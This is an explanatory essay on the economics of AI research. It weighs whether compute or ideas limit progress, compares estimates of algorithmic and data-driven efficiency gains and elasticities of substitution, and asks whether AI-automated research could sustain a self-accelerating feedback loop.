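A laboratory could look for its binding constraint, the input it would gain most from increasing, by giving some teams more chips and others more researchers, then comparing the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this experiment would be expensive and suggests instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

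Suppose the managers answered 20 percent for doubling the staff, 40 percent for doubling the compute and 90 percent for doubling both. Compute would then be the binding constraint, because doubling it helps more than doubling the staff. Doubling both helps more than the two separate gains combined, so each input makes the other more useful. But doubling the chips might cost far more than doubling the staff, so a laboratory choosing between them should compare the gains per dollar.

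How companies divide their spending gives a rough indication of how far better algorithms can stand in for better hardware. A company that minimizes its costs divides its money so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of output. Each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which output rises with 1 percent more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, 1 percent more compute would raise output about twice as much as 1 percent more researchers.

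But this rule assumes that companies can buy as much of everything as they want. During a chip shortage, their spending probably understates how much additional chips would help them.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how much compute models need to reach a given level of performance. If one model reaches that level with 10²⁵ operations and another reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, methods have become ten times as efficient. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by this efficiency. A laboratory with five times the training compute and methods three times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute.

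Measuring this requires a common scale of performance, which is hard to build because models soon get nearly perfect scores on most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty. A model should score 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on easier tests. Researchers can therefore compare two models that were never run on the same test. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

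The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used models from 2023 to 2025 and found much faster progress.

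| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| The same study, direct comparison of models | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2–400× |
| The same study, simple regression | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7–40× |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, all training | 16× | – |
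| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, all training | 60× | – |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. A developer that is catching up can save a great deal of compute by distilling a better model, but the leader has no better model to distill. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2025 study, agrees that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress. A frontier laboratory that wanted to use better methods in place of better chips should expect smaller gains than MIRI's figures.

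The data are also sparse. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement in methods every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year, so the two laboratories probably just differed in skill or priorities.

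Statistical models can smooth out such cases, but their results depend on their assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories' methods differ, and that correcting for this could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his paper.

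All these estimates also largely leave out post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. One important advance in post-training was teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Ho estimates that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. But reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer, so the extra compute used in inference offsets part of the saving in training.

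Ho's own best guess, covering all stages of training, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. A simpler comparison suggests a slower gain of two to five times a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a test of general knowledge. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year".

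### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 study implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They used ablation, which means removing a component from a model, or replacing it with an older version, and measuring how much more compute the model needs to perform equally well.

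Most of the components saved less than half the compute. A small modern model with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network developers commonly used for text before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few other changes, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold gain in small models.

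They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, had a larger advantage over the LSTM as compute increased. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the two curves to the training compute of 2023 gives the following breakdown, with the shares again based on logarithms.

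| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second change came in 2022, when researchers showed that developers with more compute should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Earlier advice had favored larger models. That advice worked well enough for small models, but following it wasted more and more compute as models grew.

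The same inventions therefore gave only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount of compute by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring. For someone training very small models, hardware may have improved more than algorithms.

By these totals, the measured gain from better algorithms grows about 2.3-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that increased its training compute fivefold a year without changing its methods would appear to improve its algorithms by about 80 percent a year, measured against an LSTM. If a stall in chips cut the growth in compute to 3.5-fold a year, this apparent progress would slow to just under 60 percent. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the laboratory would have made no algorithmic progress in either case. Forecasters who add a fixed threefold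 gain from algorithms each year may therefore be counting some of the growth in compute twice.

However, the experiments were small. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate about 100,000-fold to reach 2023 levels. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the total a lot, although the first two changes still account for most of the total when the difference in slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller. The 2024 study also tested whether new methods made performance rise faster with compute, and found the effect negligible. But it relied on published results for many different models, which makes such an effect hard to detect, while Gundlach and colleagues could control their comparison.

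If they are right, laboratories also need compute to discover better methods. A method that is very valuable in a large model may look unremarkable in a small one. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory that could run only small experiments would have trouble telling which methods would work in a large model.

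### Better data

Better algorithms may not account for all the rest of the gain either. If methods had become ten times as efficient each year, they would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by the modest differences between the two designs. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data.

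*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published in September 2026, supports him. They trained small models using different combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer model designs cut it only 3.7-fold. Together, the two changes cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold total expected from multiplying the two gains.

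Data improved partly because developers filtered it better. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer collections start from much more of the web, and developers train a separate program to pick out the text that will help a model most.

These results may not carry over to the largest models, which can learn something from nearly any text, because small models have less capacity to spare for poor text. The experiment also understates the benefit of model designs that mainly keep very large training runs stable, since small runs rarely become unstable. Finally, it tested only filtered versions of existing text, and developers can't keep filtering the same web pages indefinitely.

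Synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, could provide more. But it can make a new model look more efficient than it is, because researchers usually leave out the compute used for the larger model that wrote the text. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the compute, but that 3 percent doesn't include training the original.

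### When one input can replace another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2 and researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to chips, a cost-minimizing lab will use about 2 percent more chips per researcher. If the elasticity is zero, the lab will keep the same ratio of chips to researchers whatever their prices, just as a taxi company needs one driver per car on the road.

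A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose compute and researchers are equally important, and a laboratory starts with one unit of each:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, output is the square root of (compute × researchers). When σ is zero, output equals whichever input is smaller. The table shows how much research output grows if the laboratory adds researchers but no chips.

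| Elasticity | 2 times the researchers | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the supply of chips limits output however many researchers are added. At an elasticity of 0.5, even a million times as many researchers could only double output with the same chips.

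The first column shows a weakness of the survey that Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 46 percent in one case and 33 percent in another, and managers could hardly estimate that difference reliably. After a hundredfold increase, however, output differs by a factor of 15. Managers might be able to say which input is scarcer today, but their answers would not show whether one could replace the other on a large scale.

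### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, the laboratories should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee.

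The first calculation gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. If that is right, the two are good substitutes, and a laboratory with enough researchers, human or artificial, could make rapid progress without more chips.

The second calculation assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models. If a laboratory's research compute grows tenfold while the compute for its largest model grows 20-fold, it can run only half as many of these experiments as before. Each operation became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional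 experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include employees who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Both estimates could be wrong if the true proportion changed over time, though not if it was merely a different constant. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

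Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The first approach seems more realistic for methods that researchers can test in small models, and the second for methods that work only at large scale. Laboratories use both kinds of methods, so the true elasticity may depend on the kind of research.

### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI's use of its chips also casts doubt on the assumed ratio of experiments to final training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the company's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90 percent went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. That is nine times as much compute as the final runs used, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much, although the two sources may separate research from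 training differently. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

A laboratory with this division could make its next final run up to ten times as large by canceling all its experiments. That increase equals about 17 months of growth in training compute at the recent rate. OpenAI evidently thought the experiments were worth more. Laboratories also find better algorithms through experiments, so if chips stopped improving, finding them would become more expensive too.

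These figures leave out the chips that serve customers, which a laboratory could otherwise use for research. Serving also influences how laboratories train. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data per parameter as would make the best use of training compute. They do this to get a smaller model that costs less to run. A study of training alone would count this as inefficient, even if it reduces the laboratory's total computing needs.

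More recently, laboratories have begun to spend a lot of compute on AI agents that help their own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. That would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI has not published what share of its research compute agents now use, so it may still be small.

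If AI agents do part of the research, the contributions of compute and ideas become harder to separate. A laboratory can then get more research done by buying more chips, and a chip that runs agents more cheaply lowers the cost of each idea.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

If AI systems became good enough at research, they could improve the algorithms that make AI systems better, and progress might speed up without any additional hardware. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback loop would have to be to sustain itself. They multiply three effects:

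return to research × effect of better models on research effort × effect of better algorithms on models > 1

The first effect, how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, is set to 1 because both have recently grown about threefold a year. The third is estimated using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling a model's effective compute raises its score by about 4.5 points. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would therefore sustain the loop only if those 4.5 points doubled the laboratory's research effort, which would require each point to raise that effort by roughly 15 percent.

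For the second effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models from Anthropic that are 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by only 9 percent per point. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then lead to a further gain of a little under 50 percent, then one of about 25 percent, and the effect would fade.

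The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough. If AI only doubles engineers' productivity, the upper end of what another survey found among technical workers, the effect is about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold at either rate of algorithmic progress.

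Ho identifies an error in the other direction. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few inventions at ever larger scale, research effort contributed less of it, and the return on that effort is lower than these calculations assume. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute stays at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect.

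They also suggest that the past may exaggerate this problem, because developers expected to have more compute every year and so looked for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of smaller training runs, as university researchers already do.

Experiments with current agents suggest that the feedback is still weak. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. In 82 steps, contributors made training 33 times as fast. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each further 1 percent took people about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version people had already heavily optimized. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents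 found some improvements cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps with a harvest but can reach only the lower branches. Adding more agents would use up the easy improvements sooner without reaching the harder ones. Better agents may find some of the harder ones, so the result could soon be out of date.

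### Compute, ideas or both

AI labs spend enormous sums on chips and still want more, which supports the view that compute is the bottleneck. The scaling results of Gundlach and colleagues also support it, because most of the gain came from two changes that help little without a lot of compute. But this view doesn't easily explain why models improved so much in the year before Ho's February 2026 essay, even though training compute hardly grew. Ho thinks better data explains the improvement more easily than scale does.

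That year is good evidence for the view that ideas are the constraint, as are the small models that now outperform GPT-3 on a similar amount of compute and DeepSeek's success with chips that Nvidia had deliberately slowed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes this view furthest, arguing that if AI can speed up its own development through software alone, limits on hardware would not prevent very rapid progress. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the same research group, argues that a lack of data would slow this process but probably not stop it.

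The weak point here is the condition that software alone would be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer economic model of AI research, can't establish this because it explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Ho himself expects limits on compute to be strong, though he doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

The third position, that compute and ideas are complements, fits the evidence best. Good ideas make each chip more productive, and laboratories use most of their research compute to find and test ideas. Whether chips or ideas limit progress can then change from year to year. A laboratory that has just received 100,000 new chips may be short of good experiments to run on them, and a few months later its researchers may be waiting for chips again. Laboratories can also limit themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic paused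 some of their training for safety reasons in August and September 2026, and neither more chips nor better ideas would have removed that limit.

If chips stopped improving per dollar and spending kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would have to speed up from threefold to about 4.5-fold a year for effective compute to keep growing at its present pace. Estimates of current algorithmic progress differ by much more than that, and some are already above 4.5-fold. But laboratories are already looking for better algorithms as hard as they can. With a return to research of 1, they would have to increase their research effort 4.5-fold every year instead of threefold. Much of that effort consists of experiments, which would need chips that were no longer getting cheaper.
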